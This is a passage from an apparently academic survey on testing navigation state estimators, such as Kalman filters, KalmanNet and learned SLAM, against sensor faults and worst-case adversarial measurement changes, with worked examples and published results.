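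Some flight-control software has built-in fault injection. PX4's manual page *failure injection* describes commands for PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, that make a sensor stop, freeze, send random numbers or report late. The command names can mislead. In the newer manual, "wrong" adds a constant bias to an accelerometer, but for GPS it changes only the reported fix quality and jamming status, not the position. "Drift" is a steady ramp, so it is more predictable than a random walk. The software may also accept a command that the simulator ignores, so the tester should check the recorded sensor data to confirm that the fault occurred before concluding that a flight survived it.

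### Why the size of a spike has to vary

*Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that in a linear filter, a fault's effect on the innovation adds to the fault-free innovation, so a spike's effect on the example filter can be calculated separately from the noise. Without a gate, a fix that is 20 m too far forward moves the estimate by 0.4 × 20 = 8 m. Each later healthy fix leaves 0.6 of the error, so it falls to 4.8, 2.9, 1.7 and 1.0 m over the next four seconds.

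Now add a gate at three standard deviations of the innovation, which is 7.75 m. If the prediction is otherwise correct, the gate rejects the 20 m spike, and the estimate doesn't move towards it at all. A 7 m spike passes and moves the estimate by 2.8 m. In practice the healthy part of the innovation also varies, with a standard deviation of 2.58 m, so each size has a probability of passing:

| Spike | Effect on the estimate if it passes | Chance of passing |
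|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.2 m | 97% |
| 5 m | 2.0 m | 86% |
| 7 m | 2.8 m | 61% |
| 10 m | 4.0 m | 19% |
| 20 m | 8.0 m | about 1 in a million |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough measure of average harm, which peaks at a spike of about 6 m. A test with only 20 m spikes would miss the most harmful sizes. Li and colleagues simulated a false GPS position by shifting it about 5 km, and the flight computer switched to its IMU. A jump that large mainly tests whether the system checks GPS at all. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) takes a better approach for camera-based positioning by calculating the largest fault, in the most damaging direction, that its error check would miss.

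The Gaussian mixture in the first row of the table produces spikes of many sizes, because its wide part is centred on zero. With $c=10$, the spikes in the example have a standard deviation of 20 m, yet 30 per cent of them pass the gate. The mixture is therefore a more varied test than a fixed spike. The results should be grouped by spike size, because an average score over the whole run doesn't show which sizes degraded the estimates.

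Tests should also vary how long a fault lasts. Whenever the gate rejects a fix, the filter's variance grows by 1.07 m² and the gate widens. If the fixes stay 20 m off and the IMU is perfect, the gate rejects the first 36 fixes and accepts the 37th. By then the gain has risen to 0.91, so the estimate jumps by about 18 m. A 30 s test would end before the jump, so the filter would pass. If the error instead grows by 0.5 m every second, the average innovation settles at 1.25 m, well inside the gate, and after 40 s the estimate is 19 m off. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) reports that a gate on single innovations removed short spikes but handled intermittent dropouts poorly, and that catching persistent faults required a check on a moving average of the innovations.

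A filter can also limit a large innovation instead of discarding the measurement. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (Yang and Boyd, 2025) uses such a limit against outliers in both the sensor and the motion model. If the example filter capped its innovation at 7.75 m, a 20 m GNSS spike would move the estimate by 3.1 m, which is worse than rejecting the spike. But if the IMU produces the spike and pushes the prediction 20 m too far forward, the next correct fix gives an innovation of −20 m. The gate rejects that fix, while the capped filter uses it and starts to recover at once. A spike test should therefore corrupt the IMU as well as the GNSS fixes, because a design can handle one well and the other badly.

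### What a learned gain changes

Without a gate, KalmanNet must learn during training to lower the gain for a suspicious fix, and it may not learn to do this as well for 7 m spikes as for 20 m ones.

A spike also affects the network's inputs after the bad fix has passed. For a stationary vehicle, a single 20 m spike makes the difference between successive measurements +20 m, then −20 m at the next correct fix. The three recurrent units that *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) describes can make the effect last longer. Suppose the spike moves the estimate by 8 m and the network responds by lowering its gain on GNSS fixes to 0.1. After five healthy fixes the error is still 4.7 m, compared with 0.6 m at the normal gain. The lower gain would be appropriate if more spikes followed, but here it slows the recovery.

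A tester can measure how long a spike affects an estimator by running the same data with and without the spike and plotting the difference between the two estimates until it disappears. It also helps to plot the difference in the gains, because the gain may still be wrong after the position has recovered.

Many networks also squash large inputs into a fixed range. This limits the effect of a spike but discards information about its size. The change detector in Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, is a clear example. It converts the size of the innovation $|\nu|$ into

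$$\tanh\left(\gamma\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-|\nu|}}-\frac12\right)\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. With distances in metres, the inner bracket is 0.453 for an innovation of 3 m, 0.4997 for 8 m and 0.5000 for 20 m. The detector can barely distinguish the last two. Results for one spike size may then hold for all larger ones, but only for this part of the system. The unsquashed innovation still multiplies the gain and moves the estimate.

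### Failed motion sensors

Khan, Ivaki and Madeira, in *A Comprehensive Study on Drones Resilience* (2024), injected seven kinds of IMU fault into simulated PX4 flights. They corrupted the accelerometer, the gyroscope or both for 2, 5, 10 or 30 s, starting 90 s after take-off, in 840 flights altogether. A flight counted as completed only if the drone neither crashed nor triggered its failsafe. The table gives the completion rates for five of the faults, averaged over the durations:

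| Fault | Accelerometer | Gyroscope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 67.5% | 40% | 2.5% |
| added noise | 60% | 10% | 2.5% |
| frozen value | 42.5% | 15% | 0% |
| random values | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| largest possible value | 2.5% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

The kind of fault mattered more than its duration. Completion fell only from 20 per cent for 2 s faults to 10.5 per cent for 30 s faults. When only one sensor failed, readings of zero were the mildest fault, whichever sensor it was, probably because a gyroscope on a drone flying straight should read close to zero anyway. A test that sets sensors to zero should therefore include turns and changes of speed.

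These experiments tested the whole flight controller, including its steering, so the failures cannot all be attributed to the state estimator. The experiments were also unusually severe, because Khan and colleagues assumed that the fault affected all the spare sensors, whereas PX4's failsafe first tries to switch to a spare. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a drone would perform if only one of its three IMUs failed.

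Test results also depend on when a fault starts. The tool in *Avis* (2021) spreads faults across a drone's operating modes instead of starting them at a fixed time. It found unsafe conditions 2.4 times as efficiently as an earlier tool and helped uncover ten previously unknown bugs in the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots.

An early example of an estimator trained specifically for failed motion sensors is the car system that Dahal, Mentasti and colleagues (2024), in *RobustStateNet*, built. Three recurrent networks process the IMU, steering and wheel data separately. A further layer, called a mask, decides how much of each output to use in the prediction, and another network computes the gain. Dahal and colleagues took 1,000 recorded driving scenes and corrupted the sensor data. They set the IMU to zero, added noise to it or gradually rotated its axes, as if its mounting had come loose. For the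 wheel and steering sensors they used zeros or noise. The training data contained the same types of failure as the test. Over the 100 scenes held back from training, the root-mean-square position errors were:

| Estimator | No failures | With failures |
|---|---|---|
| RobustStateNet, gradual mask | 0.030 m | 0.169 m |
| RobustStateNet, on-off mask | 0.034 m | 0.185 m |
| KalmanNet | 0.125 m | 0.35 m |
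| Extended Kalman filter | 0.043 m | 0.20 m |

RobustStateNet was the most accurate in both conditions, but when sensors failed, its advantage in position accuracy over the extended Kalman filter shrank from 30 to about 15 per cent. Its velocity error was much lower, at 0.021 m/s against the filter's 0.164 m/s. On one scene that Dahal and colleagues ran 100 times, the filter's mean squared error was almost 500 times RobustStateNet's, so results from a single scene can be misleading.

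The position errors are surprisingly small, given that only half of the simulated GNSS fixes fell within 2 m of the true position. Even averaging all 180 fixes from an 18 s scene would leave an error of about 0.13 m per axis. The runs probably started from the true position, as they did in the tests of the motion predictor alone, so the scores largely measure drift over a short drive from a known start. None of the simulated failures affected GNSS. Dahal and colleagues generated the failures randomly and do not give their sizes or durations, so the result cannot be turned into a fault hypothesis such as "tolerates a dead wheel sensor for ten seconds".

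### How real satellite errors differ from independent spikes

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from measured distances to several satellites. Near buildings, it may receive a satellite's signal both directly and by reflection, which is called multipath. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) explains that multipath can make the measured distance too long or too short, and that the error can change rapidly as the receiver or nearby reflectors move. In non-line-of-sight reception, a building blocks the direct signal and only the reflection arrives, so the measured distance is too long. This helps skew the errors toward overestimates.

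Zhang (2025), in *Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference*, describes urban GNSS errors as often heavy-tailed, skewed and multimodal (clustered around several values). In nearly three hours of data from Hong Kong, 39 per cent of the labelled signals were non-line-of-sight and the largest distance error was 532 m. In 39 minutes of data from Aachen, Germany, the figures were 22 per cent and 640 m. These are errors in the distance to one satellite, so the resulting position errors need not be the same size.

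Independent, symmetric spikes are much easier for a filter to handle than a run of errors in the same direction. Suppose one fix in twenty has a 7 m error, forwards or backwards at random. Each accepted spike moves the estimate by 2.8 m, and the error then decays. If a building causes five forward errors of 7 m in a row, the estimate ends up 6.5 m off. The gate doesn't help, because it accepts the first innovation of 7 m and the next ones are smaller. With independent spikes, the chance that any given five fixes in a row all have errors in the same direction is about one in 50 million, so a test with random spikes would almost never include this case.

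Correlation matters even for ordinary-sized errors. Independent 2 m errors on the fixes add only 1 m to the example filter's error, but if each has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, they add 1.83 m. The histogram of fix errors is the same in both cases, so a simulator needs to match the correlation as well as the histogram. How long the errors last depends on the vehicle's motion, and a car waiting at a traffic light can receive the same reflections for a minute. Skewed errors can also bias the estimate. If one fix in five has a forward error of 7 m and passes the gate, the estimate is 1.4 m too far forward on average, however long the filter runs.

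Zhang compared several ways of handling such errors, using an estimator that combines GNSS with other sensors. The simplest was an M-estimator, a long-established method that reduces the weight of measurements far from their predicted values. In the Cauchy version, with one of the settings Zhang tested, a measurement 2.7 standard deviations off keeps 44 per cent of its weight, and one 7.75 standard deviations off keeps 9 per cent. A more elaborate method learns the noise distribution of each satellite during the drive, as a mixture of Gaussians. On an 11 km route in Aachen, the mean horizontal errors were:

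| Noise model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.31 m |
| Cauchy M-estimator | 0.90 m |
| Mixture learned online | failed |
| Mixture with the Cauchy model as an alternative | 0.61 m |
| The same, corrected for the vehicle's motion | 0.54 m |

The best learned version had about one-fortieth of the Gaussian model's error, but most of that improvement came from the Cauchy method, which needs no training. Learning reduced the remaining error by a useful 40 per cent. Comparing a network only with the Gaussian model would greatly exaggerate the gain from learning.

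Zhang also trained networks in advance to recognise bad signals. On the Aachen data, the best deep network found 42 per cent of the non-line-of-sight signals, and about half of the signals it flagged were correctly identified. In a separate test on the Hong Kong data, none of the models reliably predicted large negative distance errors, which were rare in the training data. Zhang concludes that these networks are useful for preprocessing but not yet suited to the main estimation step.

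### Abrupt changes in the noise

The online mixture model failed partly because it learned from recent data. When a car turns from an open road into a narrow street, the noise model still describes the open road. The estimator then gives too much weight to bad measurements, its position gets worse, and it updates the noise model using errors calculated from that position. Zhang addressed this by letting the estimator switch back to the Cauchy model for any measurement that the mixture did not fit. Steady noise, even if strong, cannot trigger this feedback loop, so a test needs at least one sudden change.

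Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper tests such changes with KalmanNet. They added simulated position noise to a ground robot's recorded path and increased the noise variance 500-fold halfway through each test window, which raised the standard deviation from 0.1 m to 2.2 m. None of the filters received the new variance. A Kalman filter that kept its old settings had a mean squared error of 0.38 over position and velocity together, while KalmanNet, with its weights frozen after training, had an error of 8.2. This is strong evidence against assuming that a learned gain will adapt by itself. A fixed classical gain is wrong for the new noise level, but it stays the same when the innovations grow. Larger innovations can push a learned gain far outside the range it produced in training.

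To fix this, CASA-KalmanNet adds the change detector described above, a small network that uses a window of recent innovations to estimate whether KalmanNet has become unreliable. When the detector's score passes a threshold, the program adjusts KalmanNet's weights to reduce the squared innovation. This lowered the error to 0.092. Adjusting the weights at every step, without the detector, gave an error of 0.77 and needed about twice as many updates.

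The improvement is large, but the comparison on the robot's path did not include a classical filter that adapts its noise estimate or gives outliers less weight. In a simulated test with an abrupt change in measurement noise, a Kalman filter given the time and size of the change had about one-eighth of CASA-KalmanNet's error at one noise level. An adaptive classical filter would probably have an error between that of this filter and that of one without any adjustment, and it could well match the learned method.

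A detector with a long window ignores isolated spikes but reacts late to a lasting change, while one with a short window reacts quickly to both. Both faults belong in the same run, because testing only one would favour one window length over the other. Zhang and colleagues tested one change per run and left repeated changes to future work, but a drive through a city may bring dozens of changes.

Innovations also give less information about a bias than about noise. If the example filter has no gate and its fixes suddenly jump 20 m ahead of the true position, the first four innovations are 20, 12, 7.2 and 4.3 m. After ten seconds the innovation is 0.2 m, but the estimate is almost 20 m off. A method that adjusts its weights to reduce the innovation could make the filter follow the false fixes even faster. The tests of CASA-KalmanNet covered changes in the noise and in the motion and measurement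 models, but not this fault.

### Several faults at once

Published tests often corrupt one sensor at a time, but faults can share a cause. *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons* (2021) lists the errors in the measured distances to six satellites at one moment in a street between tall buildings. Two distances were off by about 35 and 37 m, and the other four by 5 to 8 m. Adding a spike to one randomly chosen satellite's measurement would not reproduce these simultaneous errors. Methods that look for agreement among satellites need enough accurate measurements, and Zhang notes that a common family of these methods becomes unstable when more than half of the measurements are outliers.

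Several sensors on a vehicle can fail together if they share a power supply, a data cable or a software driver. On some hardware, PX4 can simulate the loss of a whole data bus, which cuts off every device connected to it. Its ordinary fault commands affect all sensors of the chosen type unless the tester names one, so the same command could leave spare sensors working in one test and disable them in another.

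The effect of combined faults has to be measured rather than inferred from single faults. When Khan and colleagues forced both the accelerometer and the gyroscope to their largest values, 7 of 40 flights finished, compared with 1 of 40 for either sensor alone, though the difference may be due to chance. The order of faults also matters, since a bias in the IMU may be harmless while GNSS works but serious if a GNSS outage follows.

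Testers cannot run every combination of faults, so they must choose which to test. For satellite positioning, *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) calculates the probability that each combination of faulty satellites would push the position error past a limit without triggering an alarm. It multiplies this by the probability of the combination, then adds up the results, with an allowance for combinations it does not monitor. Testers can use the terms of this sum to decide which combinations to run most often, provided that the probabilities include shared causes. If two receivers each fail in one flight in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail in one flight in a million. If a tenth of each receiver's failures come from a shared cause, such as a jammer, both fail in about one flight in 10,000.

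## Computing worst-case changes to the measurements

In the tests described so far, a person chooses the faults or a probability distribution generates them. In an adversarial test, a search program looks for the most harmful change to the measurements within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. If $f$ is the estimator, $Y$ the sequence of measurements, $x$ the true state and $\delta$ the change, the program has to solve

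$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|x-f(Y+\delta)\|^2$$

The worst-case error is useful even to a tester who expects no attackers. If the largest possible error on a recording is 3 m, no fault within the allowed measurement changes can produce a larger one, whatever its cause. But this holds only if the program found the true maximum, and that maximum depends heavily on how the tester sets up the problem.

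### Choosing the budget, the target and the adversary

The example filter's estimate depends on its past fixes through a set of weights. The latest fix has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24, and each earlier fix has 0.6 times the weight of the next. The weights add up to 1, and their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.5. A budget of 10 m can then mean quite different things:

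| What the 10 m limits | Most harmful change | Shift of the last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all absolute changes | 10 m on the last fix only | 4 m |
| Euclidean norm of the changes | 8.0, 4.8, 2.9, 1.7 m and so on, counting back from the last fix | 5 m |
| Each fix separately | 10 m on every fix, all in the same direction | 10 m |

The norm also affects how much worse an attack appears than random noise. With the Euclidean budget, the worst change moves the estimate by $0.5\varepsilon$. A random change of the same norm, spread over 100 fixes, moves it by only about $0.05\varepsilon$, because most of the budget goes to old fixes that barely affect the estimate. With the same filter and 10,000 fixes, the ratio would be 100 instead of 10. With a limit on each fix, the ratio is only 2, as in the earlier comparison of random and chosen pushes. A claim that an attack is "ten times worse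 than noise" is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the length of the recording.

Even with a limit on each sample, the worst-case error can be many times the error from random changes if the estimator has a long memory. Suppose a vehicle navigates by dead reckoning for 30 s, its accelerometer takes 100 readings a second, and the adversary may change each reading by up to 0.05 m/s². Changes of the full size with random signs typically produce a position error of about 0.5 m. If all the changes have the same sign, the error is 22.5 m, 47 times as large. This is the same constant accelerometer bias used in the outage tests, so a tester can sometimes guess the worst case without optimisation.

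The choice of target matters as much. If the adversary can change 100 fixes by a root-mean-square average of 2 m, it maximises the average error over the run by shifting every fix by about 2 m, which puts the estimate about 2 m off throughout. To maximise the final error, it puts nearly all of the allowed change into the last few fixes, moving the last one by 16 m and producing a final error of 10 m. For a car, a tester might count only the sideways error, since a 2 m error is usually harmless along the lane but not across it. The target can also be something that depends on the estimate. Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, planned sequences of false measurements that made a classical filter's collision warnings come late or without cause.

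The tester must also decide which sensors the adversary can alter. Shifting every GNSS fix by 2 m gives the example filter a 2 m error. Shifting every distance that the IMU reports by 2 m gives a 3 m error, and doing both gives 5 m. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes sound tones that make gyroscopes deviate and electromagnetic signals that corrupt the link between an IMU and a flight controller, so testers shouldn't assume that IMU data is safe from attack. But a single tone can't change every reading independently, so an optimisation that allows this will overstate what such an attacker could do.

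When a neural network turns camera images into position measurements, a small change to an image can cause a large change in the measurements the filter receives. In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025), altered images cause position measurements to go missing or add spurious ones to a Kalman filter's input. A test that allows only small measurement errors would not include these failures.

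Even a stated budget needs careful reading, because the same number can describe different attacks. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) uses a severity $R$ between 0 and 1 to set how much an adversary corrupts the position and velocity data that reach a small drone's collision-avoidance program. The drone observes $(1-R)s+R\xi$, where $s$ is the true state and $\xi$ is a false state the adversary chooses within fixed bounds. An earlier model by other researchers used the true state with probability $1-R$ and the false one with probability $R$. If $R=0.1$ and the false position is 20 m ahead of the true one, the paper's model gives the example filter fixes that are all 2 m off, and the estimate soon is too. Under the earlier model, one fix in ten is 20 m off, and a three-standard-deviation gate rejects nearly all of those.

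### The exact solution for a linear filter

For linear estimators, *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding the exact maximum under a Euclidean budget. It stacks all the measurements into one vector $Y$, so the estimator is a matrix $L$ and the estimate is $LY$. Let $b=x-LY$ be the error that ordinary noise has already caused. The adversary chooses the change $\delta$ to maximise $\|b-L\delta\|^2$ within the budget.

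The singular value decomposition splits $L$ into separate channels. Each channel multiplies one pattern of measurements $v_i$ by a singular value $\sigma_i$ and produces an error in direction $u_i$. If there is no error yet, the adversary puts the whole budget into the pattern with the largest singular value and causes an error of $\varepsilon\sigma_1$. The example filter has a single channel with $\sigma_1=0.5$, and its pattern is the decaying sequence in the second row of the table above.

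If $b$ is not zero, the adversary also gains by enlarging the error that is already there. The best change then has the component

$$-\frac{\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top b)}{\lambda-\sigma_i^2}$$

along each pattern $v_i$. The number $\lambda$ is at least $\sigma_1^2$, and the program adjusts it until the norm of the whole change equals $\varepsilon$. If $b$ has little or no component along $u_1$, the norm can stay below the budget for every permitted $\lambda$, and the rest of the budget goes into $v_1$. The program computes the decomposition once and reuses it for every run, so each new attack costs only a search for one number.

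With the inner problem solved, Zhang, Lee and colleagues can look for the estimator that performs best under attack:

$$\min_L\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|b-L\delta\|^2\Big]$$

Here $b$ depends on $L$ as well. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses after seeing the true state and all the noise. The example filter's ordinary mean squared error is 1.6 m². With a Euclidean budget of 2 m, an adversary who doesn't know the noise can shift the estimate by 1 m and raise this to 2.6 m². An adversary who does know it always shifts the estimate in the direction of the existing error, which raises the mean squared error to 4.6 m². *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a more realistic adversary who can use only what has happened so far, and whose budget limits the average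 power of the changes over an infinitely long run.

Call the ordinary mean squared error SR (standard risk) and the error under the worst attack AR (adversarial risk). For any linear estimator, the gap between them satisfies

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top b\|_2+\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\min}(L^\top L)\ \le\ \mathrm{AR}-\mathrm{SR}\ \le\ 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top b\|_2+\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}(L^\top L)$$

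where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The term they share comes from the attack and the noise acting together, and the terms in $\varepsilon^2$ from the attack alone. For the example filter with $\varepsilon=2$ m, the shared term is 2.0 m². The smallest eigenvalue is zero, because the filter ignores many patterns of change completely, and the largest is 0.25, which adds 1.0 m². The gap must therefore lie between 2.0 and 3.0 m². The exact gap is 3.0 m², since the upper bound is exact when the state is a single number.

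Poor observability makes $L$ large. When some part of the state barely affects the measurements, an estimator has to amplify a faint signal, and it amplifies any false part of that signal too. Suppose a program calculates a car's speed from two position fixes, and the adversary can shift each by 2 m. If the fixes are one second apart, the speed can be wrong by 4 m/s, but if they are ten seconds apart, it can be wrong by only 0.4 m/s.

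Zhang, Lee and colleagues measure this with the observability gramian, $W=\sum_t (F^t)^\top H^\top H F^t$, where $F$ is the motion model and $H$ the measurement model. If $W$ has a small eigenvalue, changing the state in some direction has little effect on the measurements. Under simplifying assumptions about the motion and noise, they prove that the lower bound on the Kalman estimator's gap rises as $W$ shrinks overall, and that the upper bound falls as the smallest eigenvalue of $W$ grows.

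They also simulated a state that rotates in a plane while the sensor measures only one of its two coordinates. With a slower rotation, the hidden coordinate takes longer to affect the measurements. As the smallest eigenvalue fell from 1.22 to 0.58, ordinary and adversarial error both rose, and protecting against the attack reduced ordinary accuracy by more. An attack test on a route full of turns may therefore understate the errors of an estimator that will spend hours on a straight motorway, where its heading is hard to observe.

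### Gradient attacks on learned estimators

A learned estimator has no fixed matrix $L$ to decompose, so testers climb towards the maximum in small steps. The usual procedure, for an estimator that runs over time, is this:

1. Take a run with a known true path and start from a random change $\delta$ within the budget.
2. Run the estimator over the whole altered sequence and store every intermediate value, including the network's memory. This "unrolls" the estimator, so that each time step becomes another layer of one very deep network.
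3. Compute the target $J$, for example the squared position error at the end.
4. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find how $J$ changes with each measurement.
5. Move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that increases $J$, then bring it back within the budget.
6. Repeat, and keep the most harmful change found at any step.

With a limit on each sample, the update in step 5 is

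$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta J),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Researchers usually call this method projected gradient descent (PGD), although it climbs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes just one step of size $\varepsilon$, so it is cheaper and usually weaker.

For a filter such as KalmanNet, step 4 must include the network that computes the gain. The estimate's sensitivity to the latest fix, a constant 0.4 in the example filter, then becomes

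$$\frac{\partial\hat x_t}{\partial z_t}=K_t+\nu_t\frac{\partial K_t}{\partial z_t}$$

The second term is the fix's effect on its own gain. This effect also carries into later gains, because KalmanNet has memory and uses differences between successive measurements. An adversary can therefore change early fixes to raise the gain, so that later false fixes move the estimate further. If the early changes raised the gain from 0.4 to 0.7, a false fix with an innovation of 7 m would move the estimate by 4.9 m instead of 2.8 m. Attack code that treats the gain as a constant can't find this strategy.

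Some ordinary parts of an estimator can make the gradient zero without removing the weakness. Suppose the search on the example filter starts from a 20 m spike. The gate rejects the fix, and would also reject it if the spike were slightly larger or smaller, so the gradient is zero. The program then reports that the spike is harmless, although a 7 m spike would have passed the gate. A search that starts from zero increases the spike until it exceeds the gate's limit of 7.75 m, at which point the fix is rejected and the spike does no harm. This is why step 6 keeps the most harmful change found, not the last one. Clipping an input to a fixed range also makes the gradient zero when the input is outside that range.

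Squashing functions cause a subtler version of this problem. In the change detector of Zhang, Ni and colleagues, the slope of the logistic curve is 0.045 for an innovation of 3 m and about two billionths for 20 m, which typical single-precision code can round to exactly zero. An attacker then can't use the gradient to work out how to avoid or trigger the detector, but would soon learn how by trying smaller innovations.

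### Checking the strength of an attack

A failed attack may mean that the estimator is robust or that the search was poor. One quick check is to run the attack code on a linear filter first. On the example filter with a Euclidean budget, it should return a shift of $0.5\varepsilon$. If it finds only $0.3\varepsilon$, its results can't be relied on to show that a neural network is robust. It also helps to restart the search from several different random changes. If the restarts end at very different errors, the search is stopping at local maxima, and the largest error found so far is probably below the true maximum.

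Gradient-free search provides a more independent check. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacked networks that forecast time series. These networks are not vehicle estimators, but they also carry an internal state forward in time. The gradient-free attack merely scaled the whole input until the forecast error would sit just below an alarm threshold. The table gives the mean absolute errors:

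| Data | No attack | Gradient attack | Scaling attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 |
| River flow | 10.6 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

On the births data, a tester who used only the gradient attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune. On river flow, the error under the gradient attack was lower than the ordinary error, perhaps because the two figures come from different test samples. Anand and Pappas also found that the gradient attack's strength depended on its step size, so testing a single step size is not enough. For drones, *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) uses a gradient-free search to find false GNSS positions that must also get past a fault detector.

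The error should also rise with the budget, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, provide a case where it doesn't. Their network estimates the position and attitude of a satellite from camera images while a simulated spacecraft approaches it from 60 m to 10 m. They attacked 20 consecutive images with FGSM, starting at six different distances, and counted how often the spacecraft missed its end point:

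| Budget (0 = unchanged image, 1 = severe distortion) | Missed approaches |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 of 6 |

Two misses cannot be the worst case for a budget of 0.1, because an attacker could reuse the images made for 0.05 and cause at least five. The attack fell short partly because FGSM takes a single step. It also maximised the estimation error in each image separately, and a larger error in one image need not make the spacecraft miss. A search for changes that make the spacecraft miss would probably be stronger at every budget.

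A defence should be tested against attacks designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues added a detector that inspects how much each internal feature contributed to the estimate, and it correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the images in simulated approaches. But they trained it on FGSM attacks with the same five budgets that they used in the test, so the result is evidence that the detector recognises that attack. A test of the defence itself would have to include the detector in the attacker's optimisation and search for images that mislead the position network without triggering the detector.

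### Published attacks on learned localisation

Most published attacks on learned localisation alter images. Chawla and colleagues attacked networks that estimate a camera's motion from pairs of images, and Nemcovsky and colleagues used printed-style patches against learned visual odometry, which tracks motion from successive images. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked a complete system for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a program builds a map and tracks its own position on it. The system, GCN-SLAM, uses a convolutional neural network (CNN) to pick out distinctive points in each image and a classical program to match the points and compute the camera's path.

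The attack is "black-box" because it uses no information about the target network. Gkeka and colleagues computed the changes with FGSM against an unrelated network that classifies everyday objects, then fed the altered images to GCN-SLAM. They used five indoor recordings and measured the share of images for which the system could not work out a position:

| Recording | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.30 |
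|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| floor | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| desk2 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| room | 0% | 0% | 38.5% | 39.1% |

These failures are serious, and they depend on the recording as much as on the budget. Tracking was never lost in the desk recording, which has small movements and many objects in view, although the average position error rose from 2 cm to 14 cm at the largest budget. Position error alone understates the damage because the score reuses the last known position for every lost image. In the 360 recording at a budget of 0.05, three quarters of the images had no position estimate, yet the average error rose only from 0.21 m to 0.30 m.

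It is less clear whether the failures occurred because the changes were carefully chosen. Gkeka and colleagues did not report a control with random noise of the same size, and some of their results look erratic. When they altered only the parts of the image that contained objects, the desk2 recording lost 92 per cent of its positions at a budget of 0.005, none at 0.05 and 96 per cent at 0.30. A second SLAM system, DXSLAM, lost 52 per cent of the room recording without an attack but only 16 per cent at a budget of 0.05. Tracking may depend on a few critical images, in which case almost any disturbance to those images could end it. Attacking the depth images instead stopped GCN-SLAM from computing any positions, but ordinary noise might have done the same.

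*SLACK* (2025) includes the missing random control. Its attack adds false points to the laser scans of a SLAM system at chosen positions, and the control adds the same number at random. The chosen points caused larger errors in the path, which is much better evidence that their placement mattered than the attack result alone. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) compares changes scattered over an image with changes confined to patches, which are closer to what an attacker could place in a real scene.

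*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) contains the attack closest to this section's problem. The network in the paper estimates a vehicle's position and velocity from the latest three sets of measured distances to four landmarks. With full access to the network, Rober, Rose and How used PGD to change each distance by up to 0.05 in an area 10 units wide. The changes pulled the estimated position towards the middle of the vehicle's circular path, so the steering pushed the real vehicle outwards. With a standard safety filter, the vehicle left the permitted area in some runs.

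The arrangement of the landmarks changed the result. With the landmarks in a square, the errors were smaller than with a triangular layout in which most of them lay near one diagonal. The distances then gave plenty of information along the diagonal and little across it. Rober and colleagues calculated this imbalance from the geometry alone, and it matched the places where the attack on the network worked best. The lesson from linear filters thus carries over to at least one learned estimator, and a tester can use the geometry to decide where to attack. (Rober and colleagues also compute guaranteed limits on the network's error, a form of formal verification.)

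There appears to be no published study that computes worst-case measurements for the two kinds of estimator most relevant here, which are KalmanNet and its close relatives, and learned inertial odometry. *TLIO* (2020) usefully tests its inertial network's sensitivity to errors in the sensor biases and in the assumed direction of gravity, but it does not search for the most harmful errors. Zhang, Lee and colleagues attacked a small neural estimator with two layers of ten neurons, using 100 gradient steps per attack. It showed roughly the same trade-off as the linear estimators, though they point out that the gradient search understates its true worst case. This is too little evidence to say with much confidence whether a learned gain is easier to attack than a classical one. It could be, because an attacker can also corrupt the estimate through the gain, but a network that learned to discount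 odd fixes might do better.

### Adversarial training and its cost

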